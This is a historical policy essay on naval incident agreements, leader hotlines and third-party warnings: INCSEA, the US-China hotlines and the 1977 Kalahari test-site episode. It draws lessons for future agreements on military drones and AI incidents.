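As the Soviet fleet grew during the 1960s, its ships and aircraft met American ones more often. Crews on both sides steered at each other to see who would turn first, deliberately bumped hulls, flew low over decks, aimed weapons as if about to fire and shone searchlights at each other's bridges. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker as it tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by another carrier, the USS Essex, and crashed into the Norwegian Sea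 while attempting one more, killing its whole crew. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) treats the Walker collisions and the bomber crash as the climax of nearly a decade of such encounters.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think the main motive on both sides was probably fear that a collision could escalate. A Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that Soviet admirals also worried about their own young captains, some of whom lacked the skill or maturity to handle a ship close to the Americans. Naval staffs negotiated the text in only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement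 in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

### What INCSEA requires

INCSEA requires ships operating near each other to stay "well clear" to avoid the risk of collision, but it does not set a minimum distance. Soviet negotiators wanted one, and the Americans refused. The Soviets gave way on the promise that they could raise the matter again, as Moss explained in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for American naval officers. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining about the lack of a minimum distance.

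"Well clear" has worked better than Schelling's reasoning suggests for a limit that is a matter of degree and open to argument. This is probably because captains in both navies already knew the international rules for avoiding collisions, which INCSEA requires them to follow. The navies also meet once a year, when they can argue over particular cases.

Most of the other rules are closer to Schelling's all-or-nothing kind. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships, shine lights at a ship's bridge or perform aerobatics over it. Ships use agreed signals, and in the first year the navies added a special code so that captains could tell each other what they were about to do. Each government normally gives three to five days' notice of anything it plans on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

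INCSEA does not stop the two sides from spying on each other, but a ship watching another must keep a safe distance and not get in its way. The agreement covers encounters that both navies could see. It has no rules for meetings between submarines, their most secret vessels, because the United States insisted on leaving them out.

A navy with a complaint takes it to the other side's naval attaché, and more serious cases go to the yearly meeting. Winkler, a historian of the agreement, described the meetings in a December 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. They were closed to the press, and the American navy had a stamp for the papers that read "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY." At one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. An American diplomat who attended called this unheard of in arms control talks.

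Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, who led the American delegation to the first meeting in 1973, had told his officers not to take an interest in any secrets, because they were not on an intelligence mission. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way. When the Soviet admiral asked where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans were still searching it. Weinel never understood why he said this. The Soviet admiral spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty.

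Weinel's instruction supports Karson and Koh's proposal to keep intelligence exchanges out of an AI incident channel. Officers trying to learn secrets have a reason to ask about more than they need to know, and their counterparts have a reason to give incomplete answers.

### Did it reduce the danger?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He took the numbers from an article that Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, wrote in 2009, more than three decades later. Pedrozo does not explain which year had 100 incidents, what counted as an incident, or who counted them. Winkler, whose doctoral thesis was on INCSEA, writes only that incidents "dropped off substantially" in its first decade.

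Any such count also depends on crews reporting what happens. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its units that they were reporting too few incidents with Russia, which weakened its position at the yearly meetings. The evidence supports the direction of the change after 1972 fairly well, but not the figure of 60 percent.

Pedrozo's other evidence is that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 without a serious incident. He cites a 1998 article by Charles Meconis for this and credits INCSEA only in part. Both navies knew what a clash might lead to, so they had good reason to be careful with or without an agreement.

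Détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the early 1970s, may explain some of the fall in incidents, because governments on better terms might have told their captains to show restraint even without an agreement. Redden and Saunders list détente as one of three main reasons the two sides wanted an agreement. The other two were the fear of escalation and the fact that each side was by then spying on the other at sea in much the same way.

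Incidents had fallen once before, from late 1968 through 1969, when the two navies showed some restraint without a written agreement. Redden and Saunders attribute the drop partly to American statements of concern. But the harassment picked up again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 ships.

The early 1980s are a better test of INCSEA, because détente was over. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules eight times around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American officials considered postponing that year's meeting in protest. A legal adviser argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach, and that the meeting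 was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow but skipped the sightseeing, which offended its hosts. They repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The United States protested under INCSEA, and the harassment stopped. Earlier that year John Lehman, President Reagan's navy secretary, had said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

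These accounts come almost entirely from American officers and officials, who had an interest in presenting their own agreement as a success. Even so, détente cannot explain why Soviet captains backed off in 1983, one of the worst years of the Cold War. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart. If so, Soviet admirals had their own reason to discipline their captains, even when relations between the two governments were bad.

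### Collisions that the rules did not cover

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Caron and Yorktown in the Black Sea. The American ships were off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, whereas INCSEA applies to the high seas. International law gives foreign ships a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a country's territorial sea if they do nothing to threaten that country. The Soviet Union held that warships needed its permission first, and the United States had sent the ships to challenge that position.

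The two governments settled this dispute in September 1989 by agreeing on the law. Better seamanship could not have settled it, because both crews were doing what their governments wanted. The agreement, the *Uniform Interpretation of Rules of International Law Governing Innocent Passage*, confirms that all ships, including warships, have this right without giving notice or asking permission. Pedrozo argues that Moscow could accept this because its own navy, which by then sailed worldwide, also benefited from free passage.

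INCSEA outlived the Soviet Union, but the two navies have not held its annual meeting every year. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* (2015), they met in June 2015 for the first time since the Ukraine crisis began the year before. They met each summer from 2017 to 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). In December 2023, Winkler described the accord as still in place but did not mention any meeting since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

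Dangerous encounters have continued too. In April 2014 a Russian attack plane repeatedly flew low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook. The Russian admiral in charge later said this was meant to show a readiness to use force. According to Saradzhyan (2020), in *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?*, Putin called it "hooliganism" by his commanders and said nobody had told him. Whether or not Putin was telling the truth, the destroyer's captain had no way to know who had ordered the flights.

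### Why China is a harder case

The United States and China have made several arrangements that borrow from INCSEA.

| Arrangement | Who made it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | The American and Soviet governments | Detailed rules, signals and a yearly review |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | The US and Chinese defence ministries | Yearly consultations, but no detailed rules |
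| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | 21 navies around the Pacific | Voluntary signals and safety rules, which do not apply to coastguards |
| Memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014, extended in 2015 | The US and Chinese defence ministries | Rules of behaviour for ships and, from 2015, aircraft |

American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the 1998 agreement because the phrase sounded too much like the Cold War. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. Officials in Beijing did not answer American calls, and China held the crew for 11 days.

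In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, south of Hainan. Two of them, which Pedrozo describes as commercial cargo ships, tried to snag the cable towing the Impeccable's listening equipment. They then stopped directly ahead of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. One of the other three vessels belonged to the Chinese navy, but it did not directly take part in the harassment.

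Both incidents happened in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast where a state controls fishing, drilling and other uses of resources. China regards foreign military surveillance there as a hostile act that it may restrict, while the United States considers it as lawful as surveillance on the high seas. Pedrozo, who advised American officials during investigations under the 1998 agreement, thinks this disagreement alone is enough to make a US-China INCSEA fail. He expects China would use the negotiations to demand that American surveillance ships and aircraft stay a minimum distance from its coast, then press for fewer missions, with the final aim of ending them.

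Redden and Saunders similarly argue that the existing rules are adequate and that China sometimes breaks them on purpose to make American surveillance riskier and more expensive. Schelling called this kind of tactic a threat that leaves something to chance. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security. INCSEA helped two navies avoid accidents that neither wanted, but it is much less useful when one side uses the danger of an accident to make the other leave.

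Pedrozo's other main objection is that a rule between navies would not bind the civilian vessels that were harassing American ships. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the Chinese vessels and aircraft that interfered with American ones belonged to the civilian agencies for fisheries and oceanography, and from 2009 fishing boats and cargo ships joined in. The Chinese military itself had behaved more professionally since the EP-3 collision. China's coastguard was later involved in two-thirds of 45 clashes in the South China Sea, according to a survey reported in the South China Morning Post's *China's 'bullying' coastguard involved in most South China Sea clashes*.

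Careful drafting could close part of this gap. The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities counts the Soviet Border Troops and the US Coast Guard as armed forces, and covers civilians they employ (United Nations, 1990). Under similar wording, China could still deny that it employs a particular fishing boat.

Pedrozo also argued that an agreement would give undue status to a navy far weaker than the American one, cast the relationship as a new Cold War, duplicate existing rules and reward a government that breaks its promises. The first point is much weaker now, because China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and has since commissioned three. Pedrozo conceded that China might adopt the American view of the law if its fleet operated farther from home, as the Soviet Union had on innocent passage.

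Supporters of a US-China agreement think the present arrangements should be strengthened because they are weak. Winkler points out that INCSEA bound two governments, while the later accords bind only two defence ministries. Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan, whereas the American and Soviet navies kept meeting when other military contacts had stopped. He therefore favours an executive agreement. He also blames publicity, since a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad flying once video of the encounter is on social media. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* adds that negotiating a binding text would force the two sides to confront their legal differences.

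The 2014 rules may have helped for a while. In 2015, US military officials said the rules had helped prevent any repeat of the worst recent encounters, according to Marine Link. But by late 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the nominee to command American forces in the region, believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, the crews were obeying leaders who did not want restraint, and an executive agreement alone would not fix that.

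### Rules for machines that meet

In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it. *Uncrewed but Confident*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that this would have broken the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement's definition of aircraft includes only crewed ones.

Several researchers want a new agreement to cover such encounters. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warn in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that an autonomous system can follow its programming exactly and still do something no commander would have wanted in the circumstances. They thought the AI of the time could not interpret an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", as a human captain can. Today's best models handle vague instructions far better, but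 a drone may run on much simpler software, and its owners still cannot foresee every encounter.

Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on INCSEA. It would create a forum where governments share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. The idea is at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that after a donor gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible, a workshop participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

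Much of INCSEA would transfer easily to drones at sea. A drone that comes too close is as visible as a ship, and governments could require it to keep clear and to signal that no human is steering it. They could also announce trials a few days ahead. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states to announce missile launches have lasted, while broader and more intrusive schemes have often failed.

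Discipline would be harder to carry over to drones. The Soviet admiral could promise to punish his pilot, and the Americans could watch whether Soviet pilots behaved better afterwards. A navy whose drone broke the rules would have to correct the software, possibly in hundreds of vehicles at once, and could not prove that it had done so without letting the rival inspect the code. Explaining what makes a drone give way would also show the rival how to force it to give way.

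The comparison is even weaker for AI systems that run in data centres. Two such systems may never interact where both governments can observe them, and AI developers have no equivalent of the collision rules that every ship's officer learns. Many developers are also private companies outside direct state command, which makes them more like the Chinese fishing boats than the Soviet navy. INCSEA left out submarines, which are hidden and valuable, much like unreleased AI models.

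The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities may be a better precedent for these systems. It forbids each side's armed forces, when operating near the other's in peacetime, from interfering with command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. A similar rule for AI would apply to the harm a system caused, so neither government would have to open its data centres to the other. The victim would still have to work out whose system was responsible, whereas a captain at sea can usually tell a ship's country from its flag.

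## Case histories: hotlines, answered and unanswered

A government that cannot tell whose AI system has harmed it may have to ask its rival. It can do so over a hotline, a communication link that governments or armed forces keep ready for emergencies. The best-known hotline connects Washington and Moscow, and both countries' leaders have used it in crises since 1967. The United States has similar links with China, but Chinese leaders have often declined to answer.

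### Why the first hotline carried text

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to send, decode and translate. Khrushchev had his last message of the crisis read on Moscow radio to save time. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a direct link to 1958, when Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962, but negotiations stalled until the crisis showed how dangerous delay could be.

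The two governments chose teleprinters, which type out messages sent over a wire, because they thought a telephone might make a crisis worse. A leader on the phone could lose his temper, answer too quickly or be mistranslated. A written message gave him time to consult advisers and choose his words. It also suited the Soviet system of the 1960s, in which the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, made important decisions collectively.

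The American terminal was in the Pentagon. According to Crypto Museum, the cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and accidents cut it several times, once when a Finnish farmer dug it up with a bulldozer. A radio circuit served as a backup, and satellites later replaced the cable. By 2013 the link also had telephone and email, the Associated Press reported. Operators have tested the link every hour since 1963, often by exchanging passages from literature. The tests show that the equipment works and someone is on duty, but not whether a leader will use the line or tell the truth on it.

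### What the leaders wrote in 1967

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War, but they find that only the messages from the Six-Day War of June 1967 were readily available to scholars. In that war Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan, and the Soviet Union was arming Egypt and Syria. Neither government used the hotline during the three weeks in which the crisis built up. Once the fighting began, Soviet Premier Aleksey Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days.

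Kosygin's first message expressed a general wish for peace but proposed no steps towards it. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Simon and Simon suspect that the Politburo had prepared the text before the war began and sent it to gain time for its Arab allies. They concede that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread.

The line was more useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. American aircraft were about to fly towards the ship, and Moscow might have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin about the attack and explain the flights. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson so. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could check the explanation by watching the American fleet.

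Those ships had already helped settle whether American planes had taken part in the fighting. Soviet media were repeating an Egyptian charge that they had, and on 6 June Johnson reminded Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government asked its ships' crews, who reported no American involvement, and Soviet media stopped repeating the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge.

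On 10 June, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin warned over the hotline that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", if Israel did not stop. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Johnson made no threat in his replies and told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, though American officials later recalled that Johnson also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon mainly credit the calm American response, since the hotline had delivered the ultimatum as efficiently as the news about the Liberty.

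They also found that the line could be too fast. Moscow could reach the White House more quickly than its own diplomats at the United Nations, where the two sides were negotiating. On 10 June a KGB officer in Washington had instructions to find out how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but his lunch with an American official came too late to matter. Leaders with a fast line may act before their intelligence services have anything to tell them.

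The hotline was used again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, but the most dangerous message of the war was not sent over it. On 24 October the Soviet ambassador telephoned Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and read him a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggesting that Moscow might send troops to the region on its own. Washington put its forces on alert worldwide before replying.

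### Notices sent on ordinary days

In 1983 a congressional working group proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have mostly handled routine notices rather than crises. Translators and technical experts staff them around the clock at the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow.

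Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia must each give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The notice states the planned date, the launch area and where the missile or its warheads should come down. It remains valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of these exchanges. Russia said it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. In 2024 it warned Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The treaty expired in February 2026, and neither side has since accused the other of stopping the notices. Most of the records are confidential, so the evidence consists largely of Russian statements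 and the absence of complaints.

These notices are easy to send because they contain little that the other side's satellites would not detect within minutes of the launch, and because nobody has to admit a mistake. In 2000 the two governments agreed to something more ambitious, a joint centre in Moscow where Americans and Russians would share early-warning data. It never opened, because of disputes over missile defence, funding and legal liability.

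A launch notice is useful only if it reaches the radar operators. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators.

### An accusation sent by email

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes three links that the United States and Russia created in 2013 for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical signs of malicious software. Their risk reduction centres would carry formal questions about serious incidents. A secure voice line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

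On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, Washington used the risk reduction centres to complain about Russian interference. NBC News reported that Washington said in an emailed message that the law of armed conflict applied in cyberspace and added, "We will hold Russia to those standards." The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* counts eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, only three of them substantive. Washington also sent technical details of the hacking. Moscow denied any connection with it and said Russia had been a victim of some of the same activity.

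The hotline delivered the message, but the effect on Russia is hard to judge. President Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and his national security adviser, Susan Rice, had given the Russian ambassador a written warning on 7 October. Rice said the hotline message answered a frequent Russian complaint that Washington was not using official channels. Officials told the committee that Russia took little or no further action after the warnings, but the committee found that Russia went on releasing stolen emails, running covert social media campaigns and breaking into state voting systems through election day. It concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Russian activity.

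The same centres had passed on missile notices for decades, so lack of practice does not explain the poor result. The recipient of a missile notice only has to take note of it, but here the sender was asking Russia to stop an operation it would not admit to running. A line for AI incidents would have the same problem whenever the sender suspected a deliberate attack.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

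The United States and China set up a link between their presidents in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries in 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes a long series of failures to make contact. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. After the aircraft collision off Hainan in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in both crises, but the 2001 delay described by Freeman and McFarland involved an ordinary diplomatic call.

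In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing cancelled several related military dialogues, which Karson and Koh say left the defence line effectively unusable, although Beijing did not formally suspend it. In February 2023 Austin tried the line again after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, China's defence ministry confirmed that its minister, Wei Fenghe, had declined the call. The ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

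The defence line's rules also make it slow. Either side must request a call 48 hours ahead, and China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes separate stages for giving notice, agreeing to talk and setting a time. The 2008 agreement makes an exception for emergencies, according to Alberque and colleagues. The exception helps only if both sides think there is an emergency, and in 2023 Beijing apparently did not.

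Setopati reported that Ely Ratner, an American assistant secretary of defence, accused China of closing communication channels to show displeasure and reopening them to show approval. Ratner called the lack of crisis communication "really dangerous", according to Fortune (2023).

Chinese experts give several reasons for China's reluctance about hotlines. Some think a hotline would embolden the United States to operate ships and aircraft closer to China, because a phone call could limit the consequences of an accident. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China is weaker than the United States and so cannot risk being as open. Others say hotlines do not address the underlying quarrel, which Beijing blames on Washington's failure to respect China's political system and core interests.

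Chinese officials may also be unable to answer. Nobody wants to speak to the Americans before the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who did so could face charges of foreign influence. Even the defence minister has little power to decide anything. When China Brief described the system in 2024, the minister, Dong Jun, was not a member of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

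Beijing has used the defence line when it was worried. It first placed a call in 2019. In autumn 2020, after unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon about China's fears, Milley used the line to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not start a crisis with China before the US election. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) similarly finds that China usually prefers private, direct messages when it fears escalation. On this view, Beijing ignored the call in 2023 because it saw little danger of war. The theory is hard to disprove, since any unanswered call can count as evidence that Chinese leaders were not worried. It would also be little help to an American official during an AI incident, who could not tell whether Beijing was calm, angry or undecided.

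Beijing lets junior officers talk to a rival along China's border with India. At least six hotlines connect local commanders there, who can use them immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. The calls cover a narrow subject, and the commanders on both sides can see much of what is happening.

### What comparisons can show

Simon and Simon found no earlier scholarly study of the Washington-Moscow line's role in any crisis, and the evidence that hotlines prevent wars still comes from individual cases. A statistical test would be difficult because Alberque and colleagues list only 17 hotlines between governments or alliances, and few have published records of their use. Governments also tend to create hotlines after a scare, as Washington and Beijing did in 1998, two years after a confrontation over Taiwan, so rivals with hotlines might have more crises than other states even if the hotlines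 helped. Leaders also choose when to call, and if they call only in the worst crises, those crises may end badly more often than those without calls.

Comparing how the lines work is more informative.

| Line | Routine traffic | Who can respond | Form of message | During political quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline | Hourly tests | National leaders | Free text | Leaders kept using it |
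| Risk reduction centres | Missile and exercise notices | Duty staff, for routine notices | Fixed details | Notices continued |
| US-China defence line | Occasional calls | Senior officers, with political approval | Conversation | China often declined calls |

Authority to answer probably explains more of the difference than technology does. In 1967 the Politburo was in session throughout the war, so Kosygin could reply within hours. Freeman and McFarland support a text line to Beijing partly because a junior official could acknowledge a message without replying to it. Washington would at least know that the message had arrived, and Chinese leaders would have time to decide together, as the Politburo did with teleprinters.

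It is harder to protect a hotline from political quarrels. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run an AI line because Beijing often cuts military contacts first. But in 2001 China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer. The missile notices may have survived mainly because Washington and Moscow both wanted them, regardless of which ministry sent them.

Routine use and a standard form matter most when a government has to report its own mistake. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The two countries had hotlines and an agreement to announce ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles. India did not use the hotlines to warn Pakistan and took 48 hours to acknowledge the accident. A government whose AI system had escaped control would face the same embarrassment, and the US-China incident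 channel would help little unless that government was willing to call first.

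## Case histories: warning a rival about someone else

A third-party warning tells a rival about a danger from someone else. The government sending it has no mistake of its own to admit, whereas India would have had to admit one to warn Pakistan. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon. Declassified papers document this warning almost day by day.

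### Moscow's message about the Kalahari

In the usual account, the Soviets discovered the site in the Kalahari Desert by satellite. Cosmos 922 photographed it on 3 and 4 July 1977, and a second Soviet satellite, Cosmos 932, photographed it again. Arms Control Wonk's *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015) also gives a version in which the source was Dieter Gerhardt, a South African officer spying for Moscow. Gerhardt told this to the journalist Ronen Bergman. Both versions could be true, since the Soviets could have used a tip from Gerhardt to decide where to point their cameras.

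On 6 August 1977 the Soviet embassy in Washington delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Carter. Brezhnev wrote that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow sent similar messages to London, Paris and Bonn. The British prime minister, James Callaghan, first learned of the test site from Brezhnev, not his American allies, according to The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

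Brezhnev did not tell Callaghan how he knew, only that he had "available information". An American intelligence official guessed that Soviet satellites were carrying new high-resolution cameras from East Germany, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a New York Times report reprinted by the New Zealand news agency NZPA. If Gerhardt was the source, the guess shows how well the message protected him. Anyone with a satellite could photograph the site, so naming it did not point to a spy. Gerhardt went on spying until his arrest in 1983.

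The Soviet Union had no relations with South Africa and could do little on its own to stop a test. The United States and France were South Africa's main suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials, and could withhold them.

On 8 August, two days after the message reached Washington, the Soviet news agency TASS published the allegation. TASS also accused Israel, the United States and other NATO members of helping South Africa develop the weapon, according to the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977). Later that month a White House official praised Brezhnev for writing privately instead of publicly denouncing South Africa and blaming Western technology, although the Soviet government had already done both.

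The timing of the allegations made the British suspicious. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023) summarises Foreign Office papers that noted how close they came to a United Nations conference against apartheid, due to open in Lagos on 22 August. A nuclear scandal would have embarrassed the Western governments there. But a selfish motive would not have made the warning false, and the Americans had a way to check it.

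### Checking the claim

At first Washington had nothing to support the warning. Warren Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter on 8 August that there was "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa. The Telegraph reports that the Americans appear to have had satellite pictures of the site already. If so, perhaps nobody had recognised what the pictures showed.

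Two days later the State Department drafted a reply to Brezhnev asking for the site's coordinates, size, layout and exact purpose, so that the Americans could form "an independent judgment". In the draft, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher, 1977), the department also complained about the press statement in Moscow, pointing out that Washington had avoided public comment when it raised sensitive questions about nuclear proliferation with the Soviets.

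By 13 August American officials thought South Africa had probably built an underground test site, Philip Farley told Christopher in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977). On 15 August Carter told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report. The Americans had had no evidence about a week earlier, and their own reconnaissance let them agree with a rival without having to trust Brezhnev.

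They were much less successful at interpreting what they saw. Analysts first estimated that the site's two shafts were 150 and 77.5 metres deep, which led some to think that a test would blow a crater in the desert. International inspectors later measured them at 385 and 216 metres. Photographs could confirm that the shafts existed, but not whether South Africa had a bomb to put in them.

### Pressure on Pretoria

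Farley proposed asking France to join in demanding an inspection of the site. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. He wanted to act before the Lagos conference, partly because South Africa might otherwise have time to disguise the site. In the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, told the French foreign minister on 14 August that Washington was also asking Moscow to avoid any step in the next week that might interfere. The warning had therefore led to limited coordination between the superpowers, in which the United States pressed South Africa while the Soviet Union was supposed to wait.

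Washington also had to share enough evidence to persuade even its close allies, who were reluctant to accuse South Africa on the basis of American photographs. The French told South Africa that they had evidence from the United States. The British planned to raise the charges only with the qualifier "if true", and the U.S. State Department instructed its London embassy to remind them that they had received the American analysis through normal intelligence sharing.

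On 19 August, Vance set out the grounds for American suspicion in a letter to the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha (*Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*, 1977). The same day, the United States stopped insisting on an inspection before the conference because officials feared that the short deadline would make South Africa more resistant (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts*, 1977). The United States would instead accept three promises: that South Africa neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that there would be no nuclear tests in the country.

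If South Africa did not make the promises, Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, was to deliver a threat at the Lagos conference. Unless South Africa gave adequate assurances soon, Washington would suspend all nuclear cooperation and take other steps, including an urgent meeting of the Security Council. The draft speech in the U.S. State Department's *Contingency Statement on South African Nuclear Program for Lagos Conference* (1977) left out the satellite evidence, though officials offered an optional sentence about it. They planned to show South Africa the text in advance, but before they could, a senior South African official telephoned the American ambassador in Pretoria and said there was "no problem" with the three promises.

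Carter discussed the site at a press conference on 23 August, which the South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported to Pretoria. Three days later the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent the denials to its embassies. Carter had not expected the South Africans to be honest. *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) quotes a note he wrote on a White House memorandum, saying that if they had to lie about their plans, Washington should "let them save face". He wanted to prevent a test. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask".

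### What the pressure changed

South Africa did not test a bomb that August, but it may not have been able to. The physicist David Albright reported in a 1994 history of the programme that South Africa had planned only a rehearsal, using a device with no uranium core, because it had not yet enriched enough uranium. A full test was to follow a year or so later. Brezhnev's warning was therefore right about the site but probably wrong about how soon South Africa could test a bomb. South Africa abandoned the rehearsal and closed the site, which suggests that the pressure changed its plans.

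The warning did not end South Africa's weapons programme. On 22 August Brzezinski (1977), in *Information Items*, passed on an assessment by the American intelligence agencies that South Africa might briefly delay a test, but that they could foresee no circumstances in which it would give up the programme. They were close to right. South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s and had begun a seventh when its government decided to destroy them. President F.W. de Klerk revealed this in 1993, as Richelson (2006) recounts in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*.

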